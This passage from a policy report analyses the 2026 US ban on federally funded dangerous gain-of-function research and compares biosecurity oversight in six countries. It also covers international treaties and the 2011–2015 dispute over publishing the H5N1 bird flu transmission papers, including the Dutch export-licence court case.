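Lipsitch cautiously supported the order, but the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported that other experts thought its wording was vague enough to stop fairly safe studies with large benefits. Critics of gain-of-function research were unhappy that the 120-day deadline passed in early September 2025 without a new policy. The geneticist Bryce Nickels, who had reviewed drafts as an NIH contractor, told Reason (2025) that the delay was very disappointing. The replacement came more than ten months late, and in the meantime the Congressional Research Service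 found it unclear whether the older policies still applied.

### What the 2026 policy prohibits

Under the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), federal agencies may not fund dangerous gain-of-function research at home or abroad. Research falls into this category if it "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" at least one of seven outcomes, and could also have serious consequences for society. The outcomes are:

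1. making the effects of a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms, built from mirror-image versions of the molecules of known life;
2. weakening useful immunity to the agent, or the protection a vaccine gives;
3. making the agent resist preventive measures or treatments, or helping it evade detection;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
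5. changing which hosts or tissues it can infect;
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
7. creating or restoring an eradicated or extinct agent.

These are almost exactly the seven outcomes in the 2012 policy and the 2025 order. Unlike the 2012 policy, the 2026 policy has no list of 15 agents, and it makes the outcomes a reason to refuse funding rather than to require review. A "biological agent" is now any microorganism, infectious material or component of either that can harm a living thing, damage food, water or equipment, or degrade natural resources.

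Because the list of outcomes is so broad, officials must rely mainly on the second condition to separate dangerous research from ordinary research. It requires that the consequences be substantially negative for public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. These consequences can include an "information hazard", a harm caused by the spread of knowledge, so an agency could refuse to fund an experiment partly because of what readers could learn from its paper. According to a footnote, officials should weigh a project's possible contribution to vaccines and treatments against its possible harms, so applying the ban still requires judgement.

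The policy creates a second category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, for work that could lead to one of the seven outcomes. Agencies may fund it only after a national body has examined the plans. The plans must show how the researchers will keep the experiment from becoming dangerous gain-of-function research.

The policy also prohibits agencies from funding any life-science research in a country of concern, or research elsewhere outside the United States by an institution or individual of concern. The ban covers even harmless work, because the policy's definition of life sciences ranges from genomics to drug research. Before funding other foreign projects that could pose a threat, an agency must judge whether local oversight meets American standards. The policy names no country and leaves the list to intelligence, health, agriculture and foreign policy officials, but the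 2025 order had given China as an example. American scientists can still work with Chinese colleagues using money from other sources, though they must name foreign collaborators when they apply for federal grants.

### Attestation, review and penalties

The lead scientist on a grant proposal must state in writing whether the work is dangerous gain-of-function research or could become so. A university official certifies that the proposal is accurate. If the scientist thinks the work might qualify, a university committee of at least five experts helps prepare a first analysis of risks and benefits. If the agency wants to fund the project, the scientist and the committee write a full assessment and a mitigation plan, which go to the national review body. The body has about 90 days to make a recommendation, or 30 in an emergency or a case critical to national security, and the funding agency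 then decides.

After receiving funding, scientists must also keep checking whether their experiments meet the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research. If an experiment unexpectedly appears to meet it, the team must stop at once and notify the university and the funding agency within 24 hours.

The review body may audit up to a quarter of negative attestations each year. Grant holders who break the rules can lose their current funding and be ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years, and the government may treat a scientist's violation as the employer's. Recipients must also accept that their compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay, a term from the False Claims Act. Under that law against defrauding the government, anyone who knowingly makes a false statement can owe up to three times the government's loss. The clause is meant to prevent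 a university from arguing that its false attestation did not affect the decision to pay.

These penalties give scientists a reason to be cautious when it is unclear whether a project counts as dangerous. Declaring a harmless project means months of review, but if they fail to declare one that an auditor later considers dangerous, their laboratory could lose five years of funding. Some will declare more projects than they need to, and others will choose a different experiment.

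### What grant holders may publish

The 2026 policy does not generally require researchers to submit papers to the government. If a journal asks, authors must describe their precautions, any information-related conditions of their funding, and whether the university has reviewed the work. The policy invites journals to consider stricter review for manuscripts on potential gain-of-function research, but does not require it. It does not mention preprint servers. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary from ASPR, the preparedness office at HHS, says the government does not intend to impede researchers' ability to publish.

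For projects that go through national review, however, mitigation plans can include notice to journal publishers before submission and other controls on sharing information. Scientists must accept the plan as a condition of the grant, so an agency could obtain pre-publication control over a particular project by contract. The policy also requires universities to avoid releasing information that compromises national security or the security of research, but it does not explain this duty further. But the policy mainly affects publication earlier, by influencing which experiments are funded and can lead to papers.

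The policy is less strict about purely computational work. Scientists may use federal money to build models and software, or to design new biological agents on a computer, unless an entity of concern is involved. The ban and the review apply once a proposal includes plans to make the agent. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) contrasts this with the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which warned that AI could help malicious actors to synthesise pathogens. The article describes a new body that will review the use of AI in biology, but the policy's text provides only for an interagency group that will "monitor advancements", with no stated power over models or papers.

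### Control through money

An agency can set funding conditions quickly because they need no new law. It can change the terms of its next round of grants, and its staff already read the proposals. A later administration can discard the conditions just as quickly, as one did the day before the 2024 policy was due to start.

The greatest weakness of federal funding rules is that they apply only to people who want the funding. In 2023 the consultancy Gryphon Scientific estimated that the private sector conducts about a quarter of American research on human pathogens, a figure the Congressional Research Service cites. Participants in a workshop held by Gillum and colleagues feared that uneven rules would push risky research into less regulated places, in the United States or abroad.

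The 2026 policy extends federal oversight as far as funding conditions allow. A university that takes any federal money for life sciences must check all its life-science research against the definitions, including work that a company or charity pays for, and report potential or actual gain-of-function research to its main federal funder every year. The prohibition covers only federal funds. Institutions without such funds are "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar oversight and warned that not doing so could affect their eligibility for federal funds later. According to a footnote, stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research by American entities would take a new statute, and a working group is to consider the options.

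Federal law requires anyone who holds certain dangerous agents and toxins, including private laboratories, to register with the Federal Select Agent Program, whoever funds the work. In 2023 the programme covered 226 organisations and 8,599 people, and HHS can impose fines. Because the programme uses a list, an inspector can establish a violation by finding a listed agent that the laboratory has not registered. Under a law based on outcomes, the government would have to prove what an experiment was likely to produce, which is harder to show and harder for a scientist to know in advance. This may help explain why the federal government has used lists in its statutes and broad judgements about outcomes in its grant conditions.

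### Lists and judgements

The 2017 framework listed no agents and already depended on what an enhanced pathogen might do. The change in 2026 was therefore more gradual than the U.S. Government suggests when it describes the new policy as a move from lists to risk. But scientists can no longer avoid the question of what their organism might do by pointing out that it is not on a list.

A laboratory might adapt an animal virus to infect mice in order to test a vaccine. The 2012 policy applied to this experiment only if the virus was among the 15 agents. The same experiment now produces the fifth outcome, a change in host range. The scientist must therefore decide whether it could have serious consequences for society, and honest scientists could disagree about that.

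A participant in the 2024 workshop said that people need a list for guidance but then treat everything outside it as automatically safe. Judging research by its outcomes can catch a danger that nobody has listed, but it gives inconsistent answers.

The 2026 policy defines "has the potential" to mean that experts expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are possible but highly unlikely. It bans projects with a "substantial risk" and sends those with a lower but non-trivial chance to review. The policy gives no percentages or worked examples, so the boundary between a ban and a review depends on how people interpret "substantial" and "non-trivial".

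### The dispute over the ban

The disagreement about the experiments is older than any of these rules. Supporters say that learning which mutations make a virus dangerous helps health officials recognise a threat in nature and choose vaccines before an outbreak. They point to H5N1 bird flu, which has killed a large share of the people known to have caught it but does not spread easily between people. Opponents answer that an accident with an enhanced virus could start the pandemic the research was meant to prevent, and that universal vaccines or faster manufacturing would bring similar benefits more safely. Nobody can reliably calculate whether the benefits outweigh the risks. The Congressional Research Service notes that no single body collects reports of laboratory accidents, and that some reports never leave the institution where the accident happened.

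The government argues that a narrow class of experiments is too dangerous to support under any safeguards. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, NIH director Bhattacharya (2026) calls the new rules a "paradigm shift" because they combine an explicit ban with independent review and enforcement. Bhattacharya has also said that the overwhelming majority of biomedical research brings enormous benefits, according to MyChesCo's *HHS Bars Federal Funding for High-Risk Gain-of-Function Research*. ASPR sees the advantage as having a single clear standard in place of several "complex and subjective" policies.

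ASM (2026), the professional society formerly called the American Society for Microbiology, disputes that the policy is clear. It objects that the definitions are broad, the line between dangerous and potentially dangerous research is ambiguous, and the penalties are high. It also fears that the ban will stop research the country needs for future outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead. The biosecurity expert Gigi Gronvall said in Reardon (2026), *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that she thought the policy was intended to discourage infectious disease research of all kinds.

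The policy's text addresses some of this. It does not prohibit the development of vaccines and other essential medical products, and experiments that experts consider highly unlikely to go wrong need no national review. But an exemption for developing products may not protect the basic research that precedes them, and the two adjectives do little to resolve ASM's complaint about the boundary. Lipsitch, who wants strict rules, told Reardon that the possible ways of applying the policy ranged from "too permissive to too restrictive". His criticism carries particular weight because he does not object to the policy's aim.

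Gillum (2025), in *Better Biosecurity for the Bioeconomy*, criticised the 2025 order and related bills for concentrating on federally funded research at the proposal stage, even though risks can appear at any point in a project. The 2026 policy partly addresses this with its continuous checks and 24-hour rule, but these still rely on the scientist running the experiment to notice and report the problem.

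Some members of Congress want a review board established by statute. A bill text from the office of Rep. Morgan Griffith would let the board add new categories of high-risk research by majority vote. The current review body is less independent. Its members must have no conflicts of interest, but the agencies that fund the research set it up and can reject its advice.

Much now depends on the agencies' guidance. The policy set deadlines of 18 October 2026 for the review body and 17 November for guidance to universities, although another passage gives agencies until mid-January 2027. NIH said in a July notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), that projects it had already flagged would stay paused until the review body and the guidance were in place. It did not say how many projects it had flagged. By September, according to the Pandora Report (2026), Gillum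 and the biosafety specialist Rebecca Moritz had started drafting proposals for the guidance and were asking colleagues for examples.

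## How do other countries oversee dual-use biology?

Israel, Denmark, Canada and China require permission by law for work with dangerous biological agents, whoever funds it. Britain and Germany also have safety laws that apply to everyone, but they leave judgments about deliberate misuse mainly to funders, universities and scientists. None of these countries' biosecurity rules gives reviewers a general power to block a paper's publication.

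| Country | What triggers review | Who reviews | Law or guidance | Privately funded work | Power over publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | Research with a listed agent or toxin | A committee at the institution, under a national council | Law | Covered | None; the committee approves the research |
| Denmark | Having, making, using or storing listed agents, equipment or non-public technology | A national biosecurity agency | Law | Covered | None in the licence; export law may apply |
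| Canada | Almost any handling of a human pathogen above the lowest risk group, or of a toxin | The national public health agency; institutions assess the potential for misuse | Law for the licence, guidance on misuse | Covered | None; authors and institutions decide |
| United Kingdom | Genetic modification, listed pathogens, or a grant application | Safety and security authorities; funders | Law for safety and security, funder policy on misuse | Covered by the laws only | Advice from funders and institutions |
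| Germany | Work with pathogens or genetic engineering; a researcher's own concern about misuse | Public authorities; local ethics committees | Law for safety, self-governance on misuse | Covered by the laws; committees only where an institution has one | Advice from committees |
| China | Biotechnology research graded medium or high risk | Government departments | Law | Covered, but individuals may not do it | None in the articles on biotechnology research |

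### Israel and the problem of updating a list

Israel passed its Regulation of Research into Biological Disease Agents Law in 2008. Scientists need approval from a committee at their own institution to work with a listed agent or toxin, and a national council oversees the system. The Weizmann Institute's *Institutional Biosafety Committee (IBC)* describes one such committee, made up of three scientists, one of them also a physician, and the institute's biosafety officer. Each applicant submits a form with a sworn statement.

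Research on an agent that is not on the list does not need this approval. Hayadan's *The council for research regulation plans to ban experiments* reports on a parliamentary hearing about the council's work in 2015 and 2016. The outgoing chair, Bracha Reger, wanted to add antibiotic-resistant bacteria to the list quickly because many researchers would soon want to study them. A health ministry lawyer explained that every change has to go through the minister, the justice ministry and a parliamentary committee, which usually takes a few months.

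The list also included botulinum toxin in any quantity, although doctors and beauticians use it routinely. Reger wanted to exempt small amounts for medical studies. The council's scientific adviser objected that if nobody had to report small orders, the council could not know how much each buyer had accumulated.

### Denmark's licence for knowledge

Denmark also passed its law in 2008, and it covers information and equipment as well as organisms. *Lov om sikring af visse biologiske stoffer, fremføringsmidler og relateret materiale* lets the health minister regulate biological agents, devices for spreading them and related material. Inspectors may enter public and private premises, except homes, without a court order. Serious violations can lead to two years in prison.

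The ministry set out the details in an order, Indenrigs- og Sundhedsministeriet's *Bekendtgørelse om sikring af visse biologiske stoffer, fremføringsmidler og relateret materiale* (2009). Applicants must have a professional and legitimate purpose, assess their own vulnerabilities, write a security plan and name a biosecurity officer, whom the national agency must approve and train. They must also update their inventory at least every quarter and report it every year. The official database now marks this order as historical and lists a further order from November 2025, so the current requirements may differ in detail. The agency still administers the 2008 act, according to its profile, *Centre for Biosecurity & Biopreparedness*.

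The original list had 72 entries for microbes and toxins but did not include influenza or the SARS coronavirus. It therefore would not have required a licence for a bird flu experiment like the two that alarmed American officials. The minister could add agents to the list on the agency's advice.

Denmark's rules on technology are more unusual. The order defines technology as specific information needed to develop, produce or use a product, including formulas, manuals and practical skills, so a laboratory may need a licence for unpublished know-how that could directly help someone build a biological weapon. The Centre for Biosecurity and Biopreparedness' *An efficient and practical approach to biosecurity* (2019), a handbook for other governments, acknowledges that not every country will want to start with such broad controls.

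These controls exempt already public information, basic scientific research and the minimum information needed for a patent application, so they don't cover most academic papers. The agency can attach special conditions to a licence, but the order mentions only conditions on storage, disposal, stocks, security and training. A separate export law might still affect a paper. *Dual use*, guidance from the University of Southern Denmark (SDU), warns that publishing material about a controlled product may count as an export and need a permit. The Dutch government applied export rules in this way to one of the bird flu papers.

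The Danish system includes inspections and penalties, but Madsen (2021) writes in *Biosecurity in Denmark* that most of the work is promoting norms and a good biosecurity culture in laboratories. This may be easier in a small country, where one agency can train every biosecurity officer.

### Canada's registry and oversight plans

The Government of Canada's *Human Pathogens and Toxins Act* (2009) prohibits anyone from knowingly possessing, using, producing, storing or transferring a human pathogen or toxin without a licence, with some exemptions. It covers any microorganism in Risk Groups 2 to 4, even if the government has not listed it. Risk Group 2 includes agents that can cause serious disease but are unlikely to, so many ordinary laboratories need a licence. The Public Health Agency of Canada's *Government of Canada strengthens oversight and security* (2026) confirms that the law applies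 in every sector, including drug and food companies.

Amendments that took effect on 26 March 2026 require the health minister to keep a public registry of agents. The minister can update it without some of the usual steps for making regulations, which should be much faster than the Israeli procedure. Anyone who holds a newly listed agent without the right licence has 30 days to obtain one, transfer the agent or dispose of it. A court can convict someone over a listed agent only if the registry showed the agent at the time and was reasonably accessible to the accused. Scientists working with an unlisted agent have to judge its risk group themselves.

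Canada requires research applicants to submit a plan for overseeing the work, because a licence to handle an agent does not settle whether a particular experiment is wise. The Public Health Agency of Canada's *Risk Management for Dual-Use Potential in Life Science Research* (2026) says the plan should explain how the institution will identify, assess and reduce the risk of misuse throughout a project. The agency's *Plan for Administrative Oversight for Pathogens and Toxins in a Research Setting* gives the reasons for singling out research: scientists work autonomously, it is often unclear who is accountable, and some institutions had relied on federal import permits that were about to end.

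The 2026 guideline is voluntary. It recommends that assessors judge how likely misuse is and how much harm it would do, and review that judgment as results arrive. They should consider whether someone with little training could repeat the work, perhaps with the help of AI, and whether a method developed for a mild virus would work on a dangerous relative. Redesigning the experiment, for example to use a weakened strain or a single viral protein, can often reduce the risk.

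The guideline also recommends a communication plan that settles who may receive which details and when. It covers grant applications, conference talks, preprints and patents as well as journal articles, because sensitive details can get out long before a paper is published. If the potential harm outweighs the benefit, the guideline advises authors to consider leaving details out or not publishing. But publishing does not need a licence, so authors who reject this advice do not violate the act merely by publishing.

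### China after the gene-edited babies

Zhou explains in *Biosafety Law* that the measures China's science ministry issued in 2017 classified biotechnology research by risk but lacked the legal status to require anyone to get approval. In November 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos whose genes he had edited. In March 2019 the ministry oversaw draft regulations that would have required approval or registration for medium-risk and high-risk work. A court sentenced He to three years in prison in December 2019, and an amendment to the criminal law that took effect in March 2021 made implanting gene-edited embryos a crime.

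China's Biosecurity Law put risk grading into statute. The legislature adopted it in October 2020, after the COVID-19 pandemic began, so the gene-editing scandal was probably only one reason for it. The law took effect on 15 April 2021, and the legislature last amended it on 26 April 2024, according to NPC Observer's *Biosecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*.

The National People's Congress' *Biosecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020) allows only legal persons established in China to carry out medium-risk or high-risk biotechnology research. They must obtain approval or register the work, assess the risks, and prepare control and emergency plans. Everyone doing biotechnology research must identify its risk class and watch for changes. The law also bans biotechnology that endangers public health or ecosystems and requires ethical review of clinical research on new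 biomedical technology, according to China Justice Observer's *China Laws Portal*.

Like the American approach of judging outcomes, grading can cover a dangerous experiment on an unlisted organism, but only if scientists know which grade applies. The Jamestown Foundation's *China's New Biosecurity Law Gives Limited Insight into Government Priorities* criticised the law for not clearly defining laboratory safety procedures or how to apply containment principles. It also noted that Chinese scientists often treat protection against misuse as part of protection against accidents. According to Lew, violations can lead to prison and penalties of 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million when the law took effect). A laboratory that misjudges its grade because the law is vague could therefore face serious punishment.

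### Britain and Germany: misuse as a matter for scientists

Britain regulates biosecurity in research through several laws rather than a single act. Laboratories must notify the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, before beginning genetic modification, and they need its consent for the most hazardous work. Under the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001, they must also notify the Home Office before keeping certain pathogens and toxins, and the police can demand better security. These laws apply to companies and charities as well as universities.

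Britain's safety laws are mainly meant to prevent accidents and theft. Funders do most of the work of judging whether a finding could help someone do harm. The Medical Research Council, the Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council and the Wellcome Trust ask applicants to consider misuse and expect institutions to manage the risk. A company that pays for its own experiment does not have to follow these funders' policies. This oversight depends on grants, as it does in the United States, but the British safety laws cover far more privately funded work than the American register of dangerous agents.

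German laboratories need permits to work with pathogens, and a separate safety law covers genetic engineering. In 2014 the German Ethics Council, which advises the government and parliament, recommended requiring researchers to consult a national commission before doing dual-use research of concern. Parliament did not adopt the proposal. The constitution protects freedom of research, and the main scientific organisations preferred to regulate themselves.

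A joint committee of the German Research Foundation and the national academy, Leopoldina, encouraged universities and institutes to form local ethics committees for security-relevant research. These local committees consider work in any discipline. They can recommend changing an experiment or leaving something out of a paper, but they generally cannot forbid the experiment or its publication. The arrangement works best for conscientious researchers who want a second opinion, because someone determined to go ahead can often avoid the committee or ignore its advice.

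### Reaching a researcher without a grant

A privately funded scientist who wants to make a virus more dangerous would need permission in all six countries if safety or licensing rules covered the virus. In Denmark and Canada, an individual can apply for a licence. In China, an individual would have to join or set up a legal entity before doing medium-risk or high-risk work. British and German authorities would examine safety, but no funder would ask about misuse, and a German scientist outside a university or institute might have no ethics committee to consult.

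The law can cover research without anyone examining how dangerous its results are. A Danish inspector, for example, can check that a freezer is locked and the inventory is correct without considering what a paper would reveal. Canada comes closest to combining legal coverage with a review of the danger, because it requires an oversight plan even from privately funded research applicants. However, it leaves the quality of the judgement to the institution.

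Most of these licences also cover only work with physical material, so a scientist who designs a pathogen entirely on a computer would generally not need one, although Denmark's controls on technology might apply.

### Treaties and international guidance

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, prohibits countries from developing, producing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring biological weapons. It permits work with dangerous agents for protective or other peaceful purposes, so gain-of-function research intended to improve vaccines does not violate it. No international body inspects laboratories to verify compliance. Members negotiated a verification protocol in the 1990s, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, whose permanent members can veto action.

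Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, has affected laboratories more directly. It obliges every UN member to establish and enforce domestic controls against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. According to the Danish biosecurity agency's handbook, Denmark's law is a direct result of the resolution. But each government decides what counts as an appropriate control, so countries with rules as different as Denmark's and Germany's can both argue that they comply.

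The World Health Organization's *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022) addresses misuse more fully than the treaty. It is not binding, though governments can put its advice into law. It includes checklists for scientists, institutions, funders, publishers and others involved in research, and the Canadian guideline refers its readers to these checklists.

The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act, published in December 2025, would require companies that sell synthetic DNA, or the machines that make it, to screen orders and check that customers have a legitimate need. This would affect scientists without grants as much as publicly funded ones, because both buy from the same suppliers. The Act would not create a European body to approve gain-of-function experiments or papers, so the differences between Denmark and Germany would largely remain.

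### Do strict rules move research abroad?

American biosafety staff fear that uneven rules will push risky research abroad. This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. Governments do not keep a shared record of pathogen projects that moved, and a laboratory has little reason to announce that it left to avoid a regulator. To confirm the effect, researchers would need to show that stricter rules caused a type of experiment to decline in one country and increase elsewhere.

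The best-known cases do not show research moving abroad to avoid oversight. The coronavirus research in Wuhan was reportedly outside the American funding pause, so it did not have to leave the United States to avoid the pause. The American company Tonix backed a Canadian team that built horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA and published the work in 2018. The Canadian guideline lists this work as an example of high dual-use potential. But the team's leader, David Evans of the University of Alberta, specialized in poxviruses, which is reason enough for a company to choose his laboratory.

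The Israeli hearing is weak evidence against the claim. When the committee's chairman asked whether the law made work difficult for laboratories, Reger replied that American colleagues thought the Israeli system was well organised. But Reger had been running that system, and the chairman still wanted faster approvals to avoid delaying research. Hayadan's account mentions no laboratory that had left the country.

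Stem cell research provides a better test, though in a different field. In 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research. In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) compared the number of later publications with the number expected without the limit. American output was 35 to 40% below that number, mainly between 2001 and 2003, and then recovered. Scientists at elite American universities and those with foreign collaborators drove the recovery. This suggests that researchers adapt to a funding restriction by finding other money and working with partners abroad, and that many can do so without emigrating.

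Research on dangerous pathogens is harder to move abroad than stem cell research. It requires a high-containment laboratory, trained staff and permits to ship samples, and the new country may have its own licensing law. Relocation is most likely where a suitable laboratory already exists and the foreign partner can pay. The 2026 American policy makes relocation harder for researchers who depend on federal money, but a privately funded team can still choose which country to work in.

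## Can a government stop a scientific paper?

A government can delay a scientific paper but can rarely stop it permanently if the authors and the journal want to publish it. After two teams made bird flu more transmissible in 2011, American officials could only ask the journals to leave the methods out of the teams' papers, while the Dutch government made one author apply for an export licence. Both papers eventually appeared in full. Dutch courts never settled whether the author had needed the licence. American courts have also left open how far the right to free speech protects publishing software.

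### Two experiments with bird flu

Virologists wanted to know whether the H5N1 bird flu virus, which rarely passes between people, could evolve to spread through the air. NIH funded two teams to investigate. Ron Fouchier's team at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam genetically engineered the virus and repeatedly infected ferrets, whose airways resemble human ones, until it spread between the animals through the air. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who ran laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, reached a similar result by a different method. Fouchier announced his finding at a conference in Malta in September 2011. He sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

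It was unclear how dangerous the new viruses would be to people. Enemark (2017) points out in *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations* that no ferret died after catching Fouchier's virus through the air, and that virologists disagreed about whether it would behave the same way in humans. A milder virus would make the paper less useful to a terrorist, but also less valuable for preventing a pandemic.

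NIH asked NSABB, which could only advise, to review both manuscripts. In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the details someone would need to repeat the experiments. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* explains that the board was mainly worried about deliberate misuse and less, at first, about accidents in other laboratories. Six years earlier the same board had approved publishing papers on the 1918 flu virus, which killed around 50 million people.

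In January 2012 an international group of flu researchers announced a 60-day pause on experiments that could make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. The pause lasted a year, until 40 researchers said in a joint letter that the work should resume. The pause did not settle what would happen to the two finished papers.

The World Health Organization held a meeting about Fouchier's and Kawaoka's H5N1 papers in Geneva on 16 and 17 February. The participants recommended publishing the papers in full because H5N1 still threatened to cause a pandemic and the findings could help health officials recognise dangerous strains. *One Study, Two Paths* counts 22 signatories from 11 countries. Fouchier and Kawaoka both took part, so the recommendation carries less weight than one from people with no interest in the outcome.

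The American board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised manuscripts, and this time recommended publishing both. The vote was unanimous for Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. The minority thought that Fouchier's paper would enable misuse in the near term and that disease surveillance was too weak to use the findings. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper online on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

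### Why the details could not go to vetted scientists

The board had never meant to keep the methods from everyone. In December, American officials said they would try to build a secure system to give legitimate flu researchers and health officials around the world access to the full papers. By March they had given up. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist on the board, recalled in GBH's *Bird flu studies mired in export control law limbo* (2012) that officials blamed "various legal and security impediments". Without the option it had preferred, the board had to choose between full publication and none, so its reversal is weak evidence that members thought full publication was the best way to handle such work.

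Part of the problem was that no agency was willing to run the system, according to Ken Berns, another board member, who also said in *One Study, Two Paths* that no good international mechanism existed for passing on the details. Fouchier estimated that he could have shared the findings with more than 100 organisations and perhaps 1,000 experts, according to Enemark. Someone would have had to decide who qualified in dozens of countries, and a single leak from a group that large could have made the restrictions pointless.

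Developing countries had a further reason to object. In 2011 governments had agreed on a framework for sharing flu virus samples, and the countries that supplied H5N1 samples expected to benefit from research on them. NIH's director warned the board that withholding the methods could put this agreement at risk. Other governments might also have suspected that a country keeping such methods secret was developing a biological weapon.

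Export law was another obstacle. American law normally exempts basic research from export control, but only if researchers share it openly. Fouchier and Kawaoka had reluctantly agreed to limited distribution, so American and Dutch controls began to apply to the unpublished details. When the board met in March, officials needed export licences from both governments before the foreign experts there could read the new manuscripts. The experts received paper copies and had to return them.

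The editors of *Science* and *Nature* had little reason to accept cuts without a system for sharing the missing details with those who needed them. Bruce Alberts, then editor of *Science*, said his journal's default was full publication because no such system existed. Daniel Patrone and colleagues later surveyed 127 journal editors in 27 countries and, according to Enemark, predicted that editors would generally be reluctant to withhold such papers for the same reason.

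### The Dutch licence

The Dutch government learned of the experiment from the debate in the United States. According to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015), many officials wanted to block the paper, but no Dutch law allowed them to do so directly. The political scientist van der Bruggen writes in *Gain-of-Function Debate* (2015) that they thought an export licence was the only instrument they had. A 2009 EU regulation required a licence to send certain technology outside the EU, and its list included highly pathogenic bird flu viruses and the knowledge needed to produce them. *Science* is an American journal, so the government treated sending it the manuscript as an export.

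The licence had to come before submission to have any effect, because the Dutch government had authority over Fouchier in Rotterdam but not over *Science*'s editors in Washington. Fouchier told NPR, in a report carried by GBH, that once he formally submitted the paper, *Science* would have a right to publish it under the First Amendment, the free-speech clause of the American constitution.

Fouchier at first refused to cooperate, saying in CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*, "We simply will never apply for an export permit on a scientific manuscript". He faced up to six years in prison or a fine of €78,000 if he exported it without a licence. On 23 April 2012 three Dutch ministers held a closed meeting in The Hague, where scientists and security experts from several countries discussed the risks and benefits of publication. Fouchier applied under protest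 the next day, and the government granted the licence without conditions on 27 April. It said it had considered the freedom to publish, health, safety and the American board's advice.

### What the Dutch courts decided

Erasmus still objected to having needed a licence at all. After the government rejected its complaint in December 2012, Erasmus went to the district court in Haarlem. Both sides agreed that the regulation's list covered the virus and the related technology, but they disagreed about two exclusions, for information "in the public domain" and for "basic scientific research".

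Fouchier argued that his team had used methods that other scientists had already published and that it wanted only to understand how flu spreads between mammals. The government replied that known methods could still produce new results, and that individual stages of the project had practical aims even if its overall purpose was fundamental.

In September 2013 the court agreed with the government on both points. It held that judges should read the exclusions narrowly, because the regulation mainly aims to prevent the spread of weapons. It reasoned that the information was not yet public because the team had made choices that led to new results, and that the journal's interest in the paper confirmed it was new. According to CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* (2013), the court called making the virus airborne "a practical goal" and said scientists may not decide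 for themselves whether their work is basic. The judges accepted that licences could delay research but considered control over dangerous technology more important.

The court's reasoning about basic research is open to doubt. Charatsis (2016), in *Interferences between non-proliferation and science*, notes that the research produced no patents and had no commercial aim, which supports calling it basic. Most experiments also have a practical goal in the court's sense, since a scientist must make something happen to learn from it. But according to van der Bruggen, Fouchier's own account was inconsistent, calling the work fundamental in some places and a way to prevent bird flu or find vaccines in others.

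The Amsterdam Court of Appeal annulled this ruling in the summer of 2015. It held that Erasmus had no legal interest in the case because Fouchier had received an unconditional licence and suffered no damage that a court could remedy. The district court should therefore never have heard the dispute. The appeal judges did not decide whether the work was basic research or whether the government could demand a licence for a manuscript.

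The Dutch government thought the proceedings had vindicated its approach. Van der Bruggen told Arms Control Law that scientists and their lawyer still assumed they needed a licence, and that anyone who disagreed would have to go to court before applying. The rule is hard to challenge because a scientist who receives a licence has nothing to sue over, and publishing without one risks prosecution. Most scientists will therefore apply, even if a court might have ruled that they did not need a licence.

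The rule could affect many papers. The European Society for Virology estimated that Dutch scientists alone publish about 100 papers a year on pathogens the regulation lists. But Fouchier could study the new H7N9 bird flu virus without being subject to the rule, because that virus was not on the list. After the dispute, the Dutch royal academy, KNAW, examined the wider question at the government's request. It recommended a small permanent board to advise scientists from the start of a project, but the government rejected the idea in October 2014, saying its export control and biosecurity offices had enough expertise.

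### When knowledge is an export

Export controls first covered physical goods, such as rocket parts and the vats used to grow microbes. Governments extended them to technical knowledge because instructions can be as useful to a weapons programme as equipment. The EU replaced its 2009 regulation in 2021 but kept the two exclusions that Fouchier relied on. The US Export Administration Regulations, which cover civilian technology with military uses, have similar exclusions with some important differences.

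| | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Export of knowledge | Sending listed technology outside the EU, including by email, or making it available there electronically | Sending controlled technology abroad, or releasing it to a foreign national inside the country |
| Published information | Technology "made available without restrictions upon its further dissemination" | Technology "made available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination" |
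| Research | Work to learn fundamental principles, "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective" | Research whose results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly", if the researchers have accepted no restrictions for commercial or security reasons |
| Manuscript on its way to a journal | No specific exclusion | Free from control if the author intends the information to become public once the journal accepts it |

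Chinese export law also has a public-domain exclusion. Under any of these systems, a researcher needs a licence only if the paper contains a kind of knowledge that the government controls, and papers on most subjects do not.

The European exclusion for published information is circular when applied to first publication. Information can be shared freely once it is public, but until then the author may need permission to send it to a foreign journal. The Haarlem court made this worse by treating novelty as a sign that information was not yet public, because good journals normally accept papers for containing something new. On that reading, the exclusion does not protect the scientist who first reports a finding.

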